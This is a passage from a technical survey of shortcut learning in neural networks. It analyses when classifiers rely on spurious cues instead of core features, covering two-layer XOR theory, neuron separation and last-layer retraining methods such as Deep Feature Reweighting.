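In the Boolean tasks, Qiu and colleagues sorted the neurons by their input weights late in training into cue neurons, which have larger weights on the cue bits, and core neurons, which have larger weights on the core bits. Almost all the cue neurons kept their larger weights on the cue bits. The core neurons were the ones whose cue weights had not spiked early in training, and they gradually developed large weights on the core bits.

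They also found this split in a four-layer network trained on staircases of degree 10 and 14 at $p = 0.9$, where they classified neurons one layer at a time. In each layer, core and cue neurons took their input mainly from neurons of the same type in the layer below.

An image network's input weights don't show which neurons respond to a bird. Qiu and colleagues therefore fitted the last layer twice on balanced data, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the cue, and each time counted the neurons whose weight was above a threshold. The last column of the table gives the overlap we would expect if both sets were random picks from the 2,048 neurons in a ResNet-50's last hidden layer.

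| Dataset | Neurons used for core | Neurons used for cue | Used for both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 10 |

Each fit used only a small fraction of the neurons, so chance alone would produce an overlap at least as small as the one Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that the network has separated the two features. Their second check, removing the shared neurons, is more useful. It lowered the decoded correlations by at most 0.055, so neither feature depended much on those neurons.

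Neither check shows that the remaining core neurons do not respond to the cue. A classifier can recognise birds from 135 neurons that also respond to the background if it combines them so that the background cancels out. As Ahsan and colleagues warned, ordinary neurons usually respond to both. Trying to decode the background from the 135 bird neurons alone would test this directly. So far, the evidence for separate neurons is good in Boolean tasks but weak in image tasks.

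The order of learning may not hold for images either. Many image networks start from pretrained weights, which often make the core feature highly decodable before training on the task begins. In the Domino and Waterbirds experiments, pretrained networks kept low cue correlations throughout training. A network trained on Waterbirds from random weights didn't learn the core feature at all.

### Why cue neurons don't learn the core feature

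Qiu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why cue neurons keep their role. Suppose that the network's output is the sum of a cue part and a core part, and that each part responds with the same strength to every string. Take a neuron with weights $w_j$ on the cue bits and $v_i$ on the core bits. Their lemma says that the gradient on every core weight is zero if

$$\sum_i |v_i| < |w_j| \quad \text{for every cue bit } j.$$

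The argument goes as follows:

1. An example affects a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active. Its pull on a core weight is then proportional to the label, times the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, times the core bit.
2. Under the assumptions, that probability depends only on whether the cue agrees with the label.
3. If the cue bits alone decide whether the neuron is active, consider all the examples with the same label and the same cue bits. Each core bit is $+1$ in half of them and $-1$ in the other half, so the pulls cancel.

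The condition doesn't guarantee step 3. For example, a neuron with cue weights of 1 and 1 and core weights of 0.3 and 0.1 meets the condition, because its core weights add up to 0.4, which is less than 1. But when the cue bits are $+1$ and $-1$, their contributions cancel, and the neuron is active exactly when the first core bit is $+1$. In those examples the label equals the second core bit, so the pulls on the second core weight all point in the same direction. The argument needs the stronger condition that the core weights together are too small to switch the neuron on or off, whatever the cue bits are.

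Even with that correction, the lemma explains only why a cue neuron doesn't start to learn the core feature. It doesn't establish whether the neuron's cue weights shrink. It also assumes the separation it is meant to help explain. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that proving the two groups of neurons stay separate looks particularly difficult.

The lemma suggests a possible reason for the forgetting at $p = 0.6$. The best cue margin at this setting is never above 0.41, so cue neurons probably have smaller cue weights. Their core weights could then more easily become large enough to affect when the neurons are active, and some of the neurons could switch from the cue to the core feature. Tracking individual neurons at $p = 0.6$ would test this.

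Because cue neurons can't change roles, they also use up part of the network's capacity. Qiu and colleagues note that a small network may have too few other neurons left to learn the core feature. Their main experiments used 100 hidden neurons, so they don't show how the balance between cue neurons and the rest changes in much wider networks.

### Later experiments

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) cite Qiu and colleagues and assume, without testing it, that separate cue and core subnetworks form early in training. Their experiments support the claim that networks learn the cue before the core feature. On a two-class version of Coloured MNIST, the network learned colour rapidly, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the bias towards colour, even though the noise was unrelated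 to the label.

Barsbey and colleagues dispute that the cue neurons are stable. They trained a ResNet-18 on Coloured MNIST at $p = 0.975$ and measured how selective each neuron in the last hidden layer was for digits and for colours. With a learning rate of 0.1, almost all the neurons that were more selective for digits after about 10 training steps remained so at the end of training. Neurons that were more selective for colour often switched.

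A neuron that switches from colour to digits may still respond to colour, only less strongly than it responds to digits. But Barsbey and colleagues also followed neurons in a fully connected network and saw their use of colour build up and then drop suddenly after a large weight update, which would be a real fall in absolute reliance on the cue. They call the drop a reset and suspect that confident mistakes on minority examples cause it. Their learning rate was 1,000 times the one Qiu and colleagues used in the Boolean tasks, so cue neurons may be stable only when updates are small. However, the tasks and networks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

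Barsbey and colleagues also reused the parity task at $p = 0.9$, but with 10,000 fixed training strings instead of fresh ones. All their networks reached 100% training accuracy, but accuracy on balanced test data ranged from 55% to 86% depending on the learning rate. A network can therefore fit every training string while learning very little of the core parity.

The closest replication comes from LaBonte and Muthukumar. Their proof for the XOR task covers the case where $p$ approaches 1, and they also ran simulations at lower agreement rates. The core feature was the XOR of two bits, which is a parity of degree 2 up to a change of sign, and the cue was a single bit. The strings had 100 bits, the network had only 10 hidden neurons, and each training step used 5,000 fresh examples.

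When the correlation was weak enough, the cue weights grew quickly at first and then fell. Around step 500, several neurons began to learn the core feature. By the end, each neuron had large weights for either the core feature or the cue, but not both. The weaker the correlation, the more neurons learned the core feature. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly, but the cue weights did not fall to zero.

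These simulations measure the cue weights directly, so they show more clearly than a probe that the cue's absolute weight can fall substantially without disappearing. They show less clearly when this happens. In one run at $p = 0.9$, the cue weights kept growing and the core feature remained suppressed, but Qiu and colleagues' network learned a much harder parity at the same agreement rate. The two experiments differ in cue difficulty, network size, learning rate and training length, any of which could explain the conflicting results.

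## Theory of two-layer networks: when the cue recedes and when it blocks the core feature

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, some networks learned the core feature while others kept predicting from the cue. They explain both results by tracking how fast each weight grows. They proved their explanation for very strong correlations and studied weaker ones with a simplified model and simulations.

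### The XOR task

Each input is a string of $d$ bits. The label is $-x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when the first two bits differ, and the cue is the third bit, which equals the label with probability $p$. The other bits are random. The network has $m$ hidden neurons and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x).$$

SGD trains both layers together on the logistic loss, with new examples at every step.

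Four neurons are enough to solve the task. Two have positive output weights $a$ and respond to $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$. The other two have negative output weights and respond to $x_1 + x_2$ and $-x_1 - x_2$. In a real network, each neuron starts with small random weights on all the bits, so the question is whether its weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ or its weight on the cue grows first.

Glasgow (2024), in *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that without a cue, SGD learns XOR from about $d$ examples, up to powers of $\log d$. So if a network fails with that much data when a cue is present, the cue caused the failure.

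### Three phases of training

Training starts with a short phase of sign alignment. A neuron can help predict the label from the cue only if its output weight and its cue weight have the same sign, and about half the neurons start with opposite signs. SGD flips the sign of the cue weight in these neurons within about $\sqrt{\log d/d}\,/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The cue weight then grows exponentially, because a larger output weight makes it grow faster and vice versa. With time measured as steps times the learning rate, the growth rate is about $p - \tfrac12$, which is 0.4 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.1 at $p = 0.6$.

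The core weights can also grow exponentially, but their initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. This is because the first two bits help a neuron learn XOR only when they determine whether it is active, which requires the rest of its input to be close to zero. After about $\log\log d/\eta$ steps, the network's prediction matches the cue on almost every input. The proof of these two phases holds for any fixed $p$ above 0.5.

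In the third phase, the cue's growth slows. With $w_s$ for a neuron's cue weight, $\bar\gamma$ for the average cue margin and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, each step changes the weight by about

$$\Delta w_s \approx \eta\, w_s\,\bigl(p - \sigma(\bar\gamma)\bigr).$$

When $\bar\gamma$ is near zero, $\sigma(\bar\gamma)$ is one half, which gives the earlier growth rate. As the margin grows, $\sigma(\bar\gamma)$ rises towards 1 and growth slows.

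The core feature's growth slows much more, for two reasons. The majority examples, which are nearly all of the data, already have large margins and so barely affect the weights. A large cue weight also almost always determines by itself whether a neuron is active, so the core bits have little influence.

### What the theorem covers

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, with probability close to 1, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as $d$ grows. With very small initial weights, this happens after about $\log d/\eta$ steps. With larger ones, it takes fewer steps by a factor of about $\log\log d$. The proof requires:

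- a minority share, $1-p$, that shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows
- more than about $\log^5 d$ neurons, but no more than a fixed power of $d$
- a learning rate well below $1/\log^3 d$
- initial weights well below a fixed power of $1/\log d$
- batches of far more than $d\log^6 d/\theta^2$ examples, where $\theta$ is the length of each neuron's initial weight vector.

The theorem describes the network at one stated time, so the paper's summary that the cue "inevitably dominates" is too strong if it means that the network would never learn XOR. The cue weight is still growing at the end of the period the proof covers, when the cue margin has reached only about $\log\log d$. The weight would stop growing at a margin of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is larger because the minority share is below $1/\log d$.

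The result still matters because a network could learn XOR alone in about the same number of steps. When the initial weights are very small, the batches must be so large that the network trains on far more data than Glasgow's network needed. The cue at least delays learning of the core feature, and the delay is long enough to matter when training is limited.

### When the minority share is fixed

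If $p$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, the cue weight has a balance point that training can reach. The update is zero when $\sigma(\bar\gamma) = p$, or

$$\bar\gamma = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is the best cue margin for a network that has learned only the cue, 2.20 at $p = 0.9$. Beyond this point, the cue weight shrinks.

LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the cue weight overshoots its balance point and then shrinks, which lets the core feature grow. But the overshoot may not be necessary. In their idealised model of a single neuron, the cue weight rises steadily to the balance point and stays there until the core weight is large enough to push it down. Taking finite steps at the simulations' learning rate of 0.05 does not cause an overshoot in this model either.

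The core feature can grow even while the cue is at its balance point. As in the two-margin loss, the pull on the core feature is then $4p(1-p)$ times what it would be without the correlation, or 36% of it at $p = 0.9$. The core feature therefore grows more slowly, but it doesn't stop growing unless the minority share goes to zero.

### The crossing time

The idealised model has one neuron with core weight $w_c$ and cue weight $w_s$, and its output weight always equals $w_s$. The margins are $w_s(w_c + w_s)$ for the majority and $w_s(w_c - w_s)$ for the minority. The minority margin is zero when the two weights are equal, so the model begins to classify minority examples correctly once $w_c$ exceeds $w_s$.

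Let $\gamma^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the cue margin at the balance point. The cue weight there is $\sqrt{\gamma^*}$, and a small core weight $w_c(0)$ grows exponentially at the rate $2p(1-p)\gamma^*$. The crossing time is therefore about

$$t^* = \frac{\log\bigl(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_c(0)\bigr)}{2p(1-p)\,\gamma^*}.$$

At $p = 0.9$, the cue weight is 1.48 and the core weight's growth rate is 0.40. In a simulation with 100 bits and an initial weight vector of length 0.01, a typical core weight starts at about 0.001. To match the cue weight, it has to grow about 1,480-fold, which takes $7.3/0.40 \approx 18$ units of time, or roughly 370 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. The cue weight first takes roughly 300 steps to reach its balance point, so the two weights cross at around step 650.

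The table gives the time from the balance point to the crossing for other agreement rates, with the same starting weight and learning rate.

| $p$ | Cue margin at balance | Core growth rate | Time to crossing | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 33 | 660 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.44 | 16 | 320 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 18 | 370 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.09 | 84 | 1,700 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 571 | 11,400 |

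The long delays at high $p$ are plausible, since few examples are left from which to learn the core feature. But the first row shows a flaw in the model. It predicts that learning takes longer at $p = 0.6$ than at $p = 0.8$ and never happens at $p = 0.5$, although Glasgow proved that networks learn XOR without a cue. This happens because the model ties the output weight to the cue weight, so a weak cue leaves the neuron with almost no output. The formula is useful only for fairly strong correlations.

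If the same equations continue past the crossing, the cue's contribution falls from 2.20 to 1.10 while the core feature's contribution keeps growing. The value 1.10 is half the log-odds, the floor given by the two-margin loss. The cue weight itself falls by only 29%. In reality, the output weight should grow with the core weight by then, but this doesn't affect the floor, which comes from the balance between majority and minority examples. At fixed $p$, the model therefore predicts that absolute reliance on the cue falls at first, and that reliance on it relative to the core feature then decays slowly.

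### What the simulations add

The simulations with 100 bits and 10 neurons support this picture for real networks but do not prove it. In the runs that learned XOR, the cue weights shrank without reaching zero, and learning began around step 500, similar to the crossing times above. The run at $p = 0.9$ in which the cue kept growing also fits the idealised model if the run ended before about step 650.

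LaBonte and Muthukumar also tracked the margins in networks with 50 neurons. At small minority shares, the majority and minority margins were nearly equal and opposite, as the theory predicts for a network that uses only the cue. At larger shares, the minority margin recovered and became positive. The proof of the third phase relies on the equal and opposite margins, so a full proof for fixed $p$ will need a different method.

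These runs don't test the theorem. For 100 bits, $\log^5 d$ is about 2,000 neurons, and the required batch size is in the billions, while the simulations used batches of 5,000. The single-neuron model also can't represent the separate cue and core neurons that appeared in the simulations and in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. We therefore have a proof that the cue can block the core feature for a limited time, but only simulations and a simplified calculation to show how the core feature recovers.

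### Losing a feature through longer training

Other work shows that a network can lose a feature it has already learned even when the data contain no spurious cue. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) studied networks trained repeatedly on the same noisy examples. The networks first learned the direction in the input that determined the label. Much later, at a time proportional to the number of neurons, they started to fit the noise. They lost the learned direction, and their test error rose to that of a model that doesn't learn features.

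*Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) shows that a network can lose a feature it has learned even when every training example is new, so overfitting isn't the only cause. The analysis uses squared loss and keeps each neuron's input weights at a fixed length. Two numbers then describe a very wide network: the alignment $R$ between the neurons and the relevant direction, and the output weight $a$. At first, $R$ changes quickly while $a$ stays almost constant. Then $R$ and $a$ drift together along a curve, and on some parts of this curve $R$ moves back towards zero.

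For example, let $z$ be the input's component along the relevant direction, with a standard normal distribution, and let the target be $z - (z^2 - 1)$. A neuron with input $u$ responds with $u + (u^2 - 1)$, so its curvature has the wrong sign. In a wide network, the output's linear coefficient is $aR$ and its quadratic coefficient is $aR^2$. Matching the target requires $aR = 1$ and $aR^2 = -1$, which is impossible while $a$ is positive. Making $R$ small and $a$ large can still reduce the loss, because it brings $aR$ close to 1 while shrinking the unwanted quadratic part. On the slow curve, $a$ is 5.8 at $R = 0.1$ and 96 at $R = 0.01$.

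In this example, the network reaches such a state from any positive starting value of $a$. A perfect solution exists at $a = -1$ and $R = -1$, but training doesn't reach it. More generally, Imai and colleagues proved that $R$ tends to zero and $a$ to infinity when the activation's low-order curvature is missing from the target or has the opposite sign, provided $a$ starts large enough. The alignment falls as a power of time, with an exponent of $-1/3$ in the example, so total training time must grow eightfold to halve the alignment.

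The proof assumes that the fast and slow changes separate completely, an assumption the researchers support with numerical results. In simulations of ordinary networks with 500 and 1,000 neurons, alignment also declined gradually over 10,000 steps while the output weights grew.

But the linear part can gain influence even as its alignment falls. In the example, its contribution, $aR$, rises from 0.58 to 0.96 while the alignment falls tenfold. If a spurious cue behaved like this linear part, the network would rely on it no less than before, even though the cue's first-layer weights had shrunk. The network stops representing the curved part of the target. This is worrying for tasks like XOR, where the core feature is curved and the cue is linear, but nobody has extended the theory to data with both.

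### Training examples as players in a game

Li and colleagues start from a network that already has separate core and cue subnetworks, and treat each training example as a player in a game. An example that uses the core strategy strengthens the core subnetwork and weakens the cue subnetwork by a fraction $g$ of that amount. An example that uses the shortcut strategy strengthens the cue subnetwork and also strengthens the core subnetwork by a fraction $g$ of that amount. The payoff is the reduction in the example's own squared loss. Examples tend to switch to the strategy with the higher payoff, but occasionally switch at random.

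Suppose that $g = 0.5$ and that the subnetworks' strengths are 0.4 for the cue and 0.02 for the core feature, the starting values in the paper's simulations. The payoffs, up to a common factor, are then:

| Strategy of the example | When training updates the core subnetwork | When training updates the cue subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| Shortcut | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The core strategy has the highest payoff if all examples use it, but with these numbers, its payoff exceeds the shortcut's only if more than 57% of examples already use it.

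If each update uses the whole training set, all examples eventually adopt the shortcut strategy. The proof requires that the cue subnetwork isn't too far ahead of the core subnetwork. (The printed theorem reverses this difference, but the proof uses it correctly.) With small random batches, a few core examples can land in the same batch and earn the high payoff there. All examples then eventually switch to the core strategy, if that strategy has the higher best payoff and the training set is large enough. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* reports a similar contrast and proves that SGD reduces reliance on the cue in linear models.

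Whether the core strategy removes the cue depends on $g$. Suppose all examples use the core strategy and the data contain no noise. With $g = 0.5$, the equations predict that the cue subnetwork's strength falls from 0.40 to about $-0.07$, which is close to replacement. With $g = 0.1$, the strength stops at 0.30, so the cue persists. Li and colleagues didn't analyse the effect of this fraction in detail. In their simulations, the cue subnetwork shrank when randomness from batches was high, but noise in the data could leave it stronger than the core subnetwork.

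The switching rule is an assumption and doesn't follow from gradient descent. SGD with a very small learning rate closely approximates full-batch gradient descent, so the sharp contrast between the two methods can't hold at every learning rate. Yet the theorems include no condition on the learning rate.

The experimental support is also limited. On Coloured MNIST at $p = 0.9$, grouping the examples by their effects on the weights still separated them by colour after full-batch training, but by digit after training with batches of 128. Test accuracy was 97.10% and 98.06% respectively, on data with the same correlation as in training. Even if every error was on a minority image, accuracy on those images would have been about 71% and 81%, so the difference in reliance may be modest. To check for separate subnetworks, the researchers refitted the last layer of one trained network. Three of its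 32 neurons were enough to read out the digit, and one other was enough to read out the colour.

### Retraining without part of the data

*Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that the cue's share of the representation can vanish even as its weight grows without limit. The paper studies machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a model. The standard for success is a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data.

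In the paper's example, the cue equals the label multiplied by a constant $c$, so it predicts the label correctly on every training example. The label equals the product of two core bits in most of the data and the negative of that product in the remaining fraction $\varepsilon$. The core bits are scaled so that these two opposite patterns cancel out. A network trained on all the data therefore learns only the cue, and its weights on the core bits never change. After the fraction $\varepsilon$ is removed, the core bits predict the label perfectly, and a retrained network learns them.

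The network has a single weight for the cue but squares its response to the core bits. Under full-batch gradient flow on the logistic loss, the two contributions are

$$\gamma_s = \frac{c^2}{\varepsilon}\,G, \qquad \gamma_c = \varepsilon\,\delta^2 \sinh(2G),$$

where $\delta$ is the initial size of the core weights and $G$ increases without limit as training continues. The cue's contribution grows in proportion to $G$, while the core feature's grows exponentially in $G$. The following values come from these formulas with $c = 1$, $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

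| Training time | $\gamma_s$ | $\gamma_c$ | $\gamma_s/\gamma_c$ | Cue's share of feature variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.72 | 49% |
| $9 \times 10^5$ | 5.0 | 10.9 | 0.46 | 6% |
| $3 \times 10^{36}$ | 7.5 | 80.7 | 0.09 | 0.3% |

Absolute reliance triples while relative reliance falls by 95%. The variance share makes the fall look even larger because it depends on the squares of the contributions. In the second row, the cue explains only 6% of the variance but still contributes almost half as much to the margin as the core feature.

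Dolgova and colleagues emphasise that removing an arbitrarily small part of the data is enough to change which feature eventually dominates. This is true in the limit of infinite training, but with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the core feature doesn't catch up with the cue until after time $10^{49}$.

The cue keeps growing because no remaining example contradicts it, so this is a case of $p = 1$. The core feature still comes to outweigh it because of the network's design. If the cue also depended on a product of two trained weights, as it does in the ReLU network, its contribution would grow exponentially too and, with the values in the table, faster than the core feature's.

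### Why the predictions differ

The table compares the theories on the three outcomes. The theory of Imai and colleagues has no cue, so its entry describes a linear feature that plays that role.

| Theory | Predicted outcome | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| LaBonte and Muthukumar, theorem | persistence up to a stated time | the minority share shrinks towards zero |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar, fixed $p$ | slow relative decay | a fixed minority share opposes the cue under logistic loss |
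| Imai and colleagues | persistence of a linear feature's contribution, despite lost alignment | the activation's curvature doesn't fit the target |
| Li and colleagues, full batch | persistence | examples adopt whichever strategy pays best on average |
| Li and colleagues, small batches | replacement if $g$ is large enough | core examples weaken the cue subnetwork |
| Dolgova and colleagues | slow relative decay, with growing absolute reliance | the cue has one weight, while the core feature uses products of weights |

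The model with fixed $p$ is closest to ordinary classification because it combines logistic loss, a minority group and a cue that passes through both layers. Its prediction of slow relative decay is therefore the most relevant of these predictions for networks that can't memorise the exceptions. The clearest contrast is with the small-batch game, in which the cue's contribution can fall to zero.

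Part of that difference may come from the loss rather than the game, because squared loss also removes the cue in the two-feature model. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training the same network on the XOR task with each loss and several batch sizes.

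## The last layer: how the cue persists there and how retraining removes it

The cue's contribution to the output depends on how strongly the representation responds to the cue and on the last-layer weights that multiply those responses. The output is

$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j h_j(x),$$

where $h_j$ are the activations of the last hidden layer and $w_j$ are the last layer's weights. If flipping the cue changes activation $j$ by $\Delta_j$, the output changes by $\sum_j w_j \Delta_j$, which has size $2\gamma_s$. New weights can bring this sum to zero while every $\Delta_j$ stays the same.

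For example, suppose one neuron outputs $f_c + f_s$ and another outputs $f_s$ alone. Last-layer weights of 3 and 1 give $\gamma_c = 3$ and $\gamma_s = 4$, so the network gets every minority example wrong. Weights of 3 and $-3$ give $\gamma_c = 3$ and $\gamma_s = 0$. Without the second neuron, $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_s$ would be equal for any choice of weight.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

Deep Feature Reweighting is the best-known form of last-layer retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues carried it out in five steps:

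1. Train the whole network on the ordinary, biased training data. For Waterbirds and CelebA, this was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Take held-out examples whose groups are known. Keep all of the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the frozen network's activations on these examples. Add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero.
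5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

The penalty strength is the only setting to tune. The table gives test accuracy before and after retraining, with the average weighted by each group's share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
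| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy falls because the cue agrees with the label in most of the data, so a model that relies on it less misclassifies more examples in the majority groups.

Group DRO, which trains the whole network to minimise the loss of the worst group, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. It needs group labels for every training example, while Deep Feature Reweighting needs them only for the held-out data. But the comparison slightly favours Deep Feature Reweighting, because that method also fits weights to the held-out data, which group DRO used only for tuning.

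The balanced sets were small relative to the number of activations, which is why Kirichenko and colleagues used an L1 penalty. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) studied limited data in a simpler problem, where one class is rare and there is no cue. The rare class should be weighted by the ratio of the class sizes when data is plentiful, but it needs a larger weight when data is limited. If the rare class makes up 20% of the examples, their formula for squared loss gives a weight of 7 instead of 4 with five examples per activation, and no weight equalises the two classes' errors with 2.5 or fewer. They also found that discarding examples from the common class gave higher error than weighting, because it left less data. Averaging over ten subsets, as in step 5, uses some of the examples that each balanced subset leaves out.

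### How much of the core feature ordinary training provides

On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after group DRO. After they refitted each network's last layer on balanced data, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively, so group DRO's advantage lay in its last layer. Across six image and text datasets, none of the methods designed to resist spurious cues beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 percentage points after refitting. On nearly every dataset, refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, so their last layers were already close to the best available for their representations.

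Networks trained on Waterbirds got most of the core feature from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues also refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 that had been trained only on ImageNet, and it reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Training the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised this to 92.9%. For a larger network, ConvNeXt Large, the same training raised it only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Ordinary training on Waterbirds mainly added a last layer that used the background, which left the whole network less accurate on the worst group than a balanced linear layer on top of ImageNet features.

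Kirichenko and colleagues' Dominoes experiments are better evidence that networks can learn the core feature from biased data, because the networks in those experiments started from random weights. At $p = 0.95$ and $0.99$, a linear classifier decoded the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained without the cue recognised it. When the core feature was digits or clothing, decoding worked well even at $p = 1$, where the networks' own worst-group accuracy was 0%.

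### What retraining does to the weights

Qiu and colleagues measured how retraining changes the last layer in their Boolean tasks, where separate neurons encode the cue and the core feature. They refitted the layer once on data with the original correlation and once on balanced data, then averaged its weights on each kind of neuron.

| Task | Last layer | Core weight | Cue weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
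| Parity | original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| Parity | refitted, biased data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.6 |
| Parity | refitted, balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |
| Staircase | original | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| Staircase | refitted, biased data | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| Staircase | refitted, balanced data | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

After balanced refitting, both absolute and relative reliance on the cue are close to zero. The ratio of 57 is imprecise because the cue weight is rounded to 0.01, so the true ratio could be anywhere between 38 and 114.

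The two-margin loss explains why balancing has this effect. When the groups are balanced ($p = 0.5$), a cue margin of zero minimizes the loss for any core margin, because the opposing effects of majority and minority examples on the cue margin cancel there.

Under the same loss, the first few minority examples should help most. With a large core margin, lowering $p$ from 0.95 to 0.85 reduces the best cue margin by 0.60, while lowering $p$ from 0.60 to 0.50 reduces it by only 0.20. On a hard staircase task, Qiu and colleagues found the largest gain from a small amount of balanced data. They also found that retraining helped most early in training, which is consistent with the loss because the best cue margin is larger when the core margin is small.

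### Refitting on biased data

Qiu and colleagues report that refitting on the biased training data with a strong L1 penalty also made the networks much more robust. This is surprising, because the cue is still predictive there. The two-feature model suggests how the penalty could help. Let the core activation have size 1 and the cue activation size $B$. When the cue has no weight, the loss pulls on the cue weight $B(2p-1)$ times as hard as on the core weight. At the best solution, the pull on the core weight exactly balances the penalty, which is equally strong for both weights. The cue therefore gets no weight at all if

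$$B \le \frac{1}{2p-1}.$$

At $p = 0.9$, the cue drops out if its activation is at most 1.25 times as large as the core feature's. Above that ratio, the cue keeps some weight, and at high $p$ the ratio doesn't have to be much above 1 for this to happen. The measured weights show only a partial effect. In the parity task, the penalty cut the cue weight much more than the core weight, but in the staircase task it cut both by about 90%.

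Retraining on biased data doesn't seem to help without a penalty. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of the training data and of the held-out data separately, from $p \approx 0.95$ to $p = 0.5$. They kept the amount of data constant and gave the ordinary networks the held-out examples as extra training data. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. The retrained networks scored about as well as ordinary networks trained at the held-out set's agreement rate, and the two sets of scores had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

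Earlier work had reported gains from refitting the last layer on held-out data as skewed as the training data. Hill and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to hidden improvements in balance. The standard Waterbirds validation set, for instance, is better balanced than the training set, and some methods give more weight to examples that the original network got wrong, many of which are minority examples. The researchers had first suspected that the refitted layer benefited from converging to the max-margin solution, but it was still far from that solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

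### The cue stays in the representation

Last-layer retraining can't make the cue less decodable, because it leaves the representation unchanged. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to predict the background from a trained network's representation. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.4%, about the same as when predicting the bird. Training on the dataset had no consistent effect on how decodable the background was. On CelebA, gender became less decodable in many networks during training, though it was still represented.

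Retraining removes more of the cue's influence on the output when the last layer can separate the two features well. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, tested this on Dominoes images with a digit as the cue and a CIFAR-10 photograph as the core feature. They replaced either the digit or the photograph with one from another image and measured how much the network's outputs changed. The digit accounted for 30.1% of the total effect before retraining and 18.4% after it, compared with 4.4% in a network trained on data where the digit did not predict the label.

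They trace the remaining influence to average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image just before the last layer. The same channel often responded to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another, so averaging mixed the two. When they replaced the average with a learned weighting of locations and retrained it together with the last layer, the digit's share fell to 4.8%.

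This casts doubt on the claim that image networks keep the cue and the core feature in separate neurons. If the neurons were separate, refitting could give the cue neurons zero weight. A linear layer can still cancel a cue in mixed neurons, as in the example with weights of 3 and $-3$, but an L1 penalty discourages large opposing weights. Wang and Lu found that the background in Waterbirds kept about two thirds of its measured effect after retraining, which also suggests that retraining often reduces the cue's influence without eliminating it.

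Removing the cue from the representation isn't necessarily a better approach. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods that use a language model to name the likely cues and then remove them from a frozen network's features. On UrbanCars, a linear classifier fitted to the unmodified features had a worst-group accuracy of 38.7%. Three of these methods lowered it to between 3.2% and 11.3% and also lowered overall accuracy.

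### When the core feature is missing

Retraining the last layer can't recover a core feature that the representation lacks, and recent methods still depend on the feature being there. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026), for example, assumes that a frozen representation often retains enough of the core features for the task.

That premise fails in some of the experiments above. In Kirichenko and colleagues' Dominoes images, the core feature was hard to decode when the cue was perfect and much simpler than the core feature, as with digits above photographs of cars and trucks. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights did poorly even after retraining, and Qiu and colleagues also failed to teach such a network the core feature. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, so it is unclear how much of this failure is due to the background and how much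 to the small dataset.

A network can also compute the core feature and then lose it before the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that earlier blocks usually encoded the shortcut, while later blocks lost the core feature. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore refitted a classifier on selected features from every layer, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

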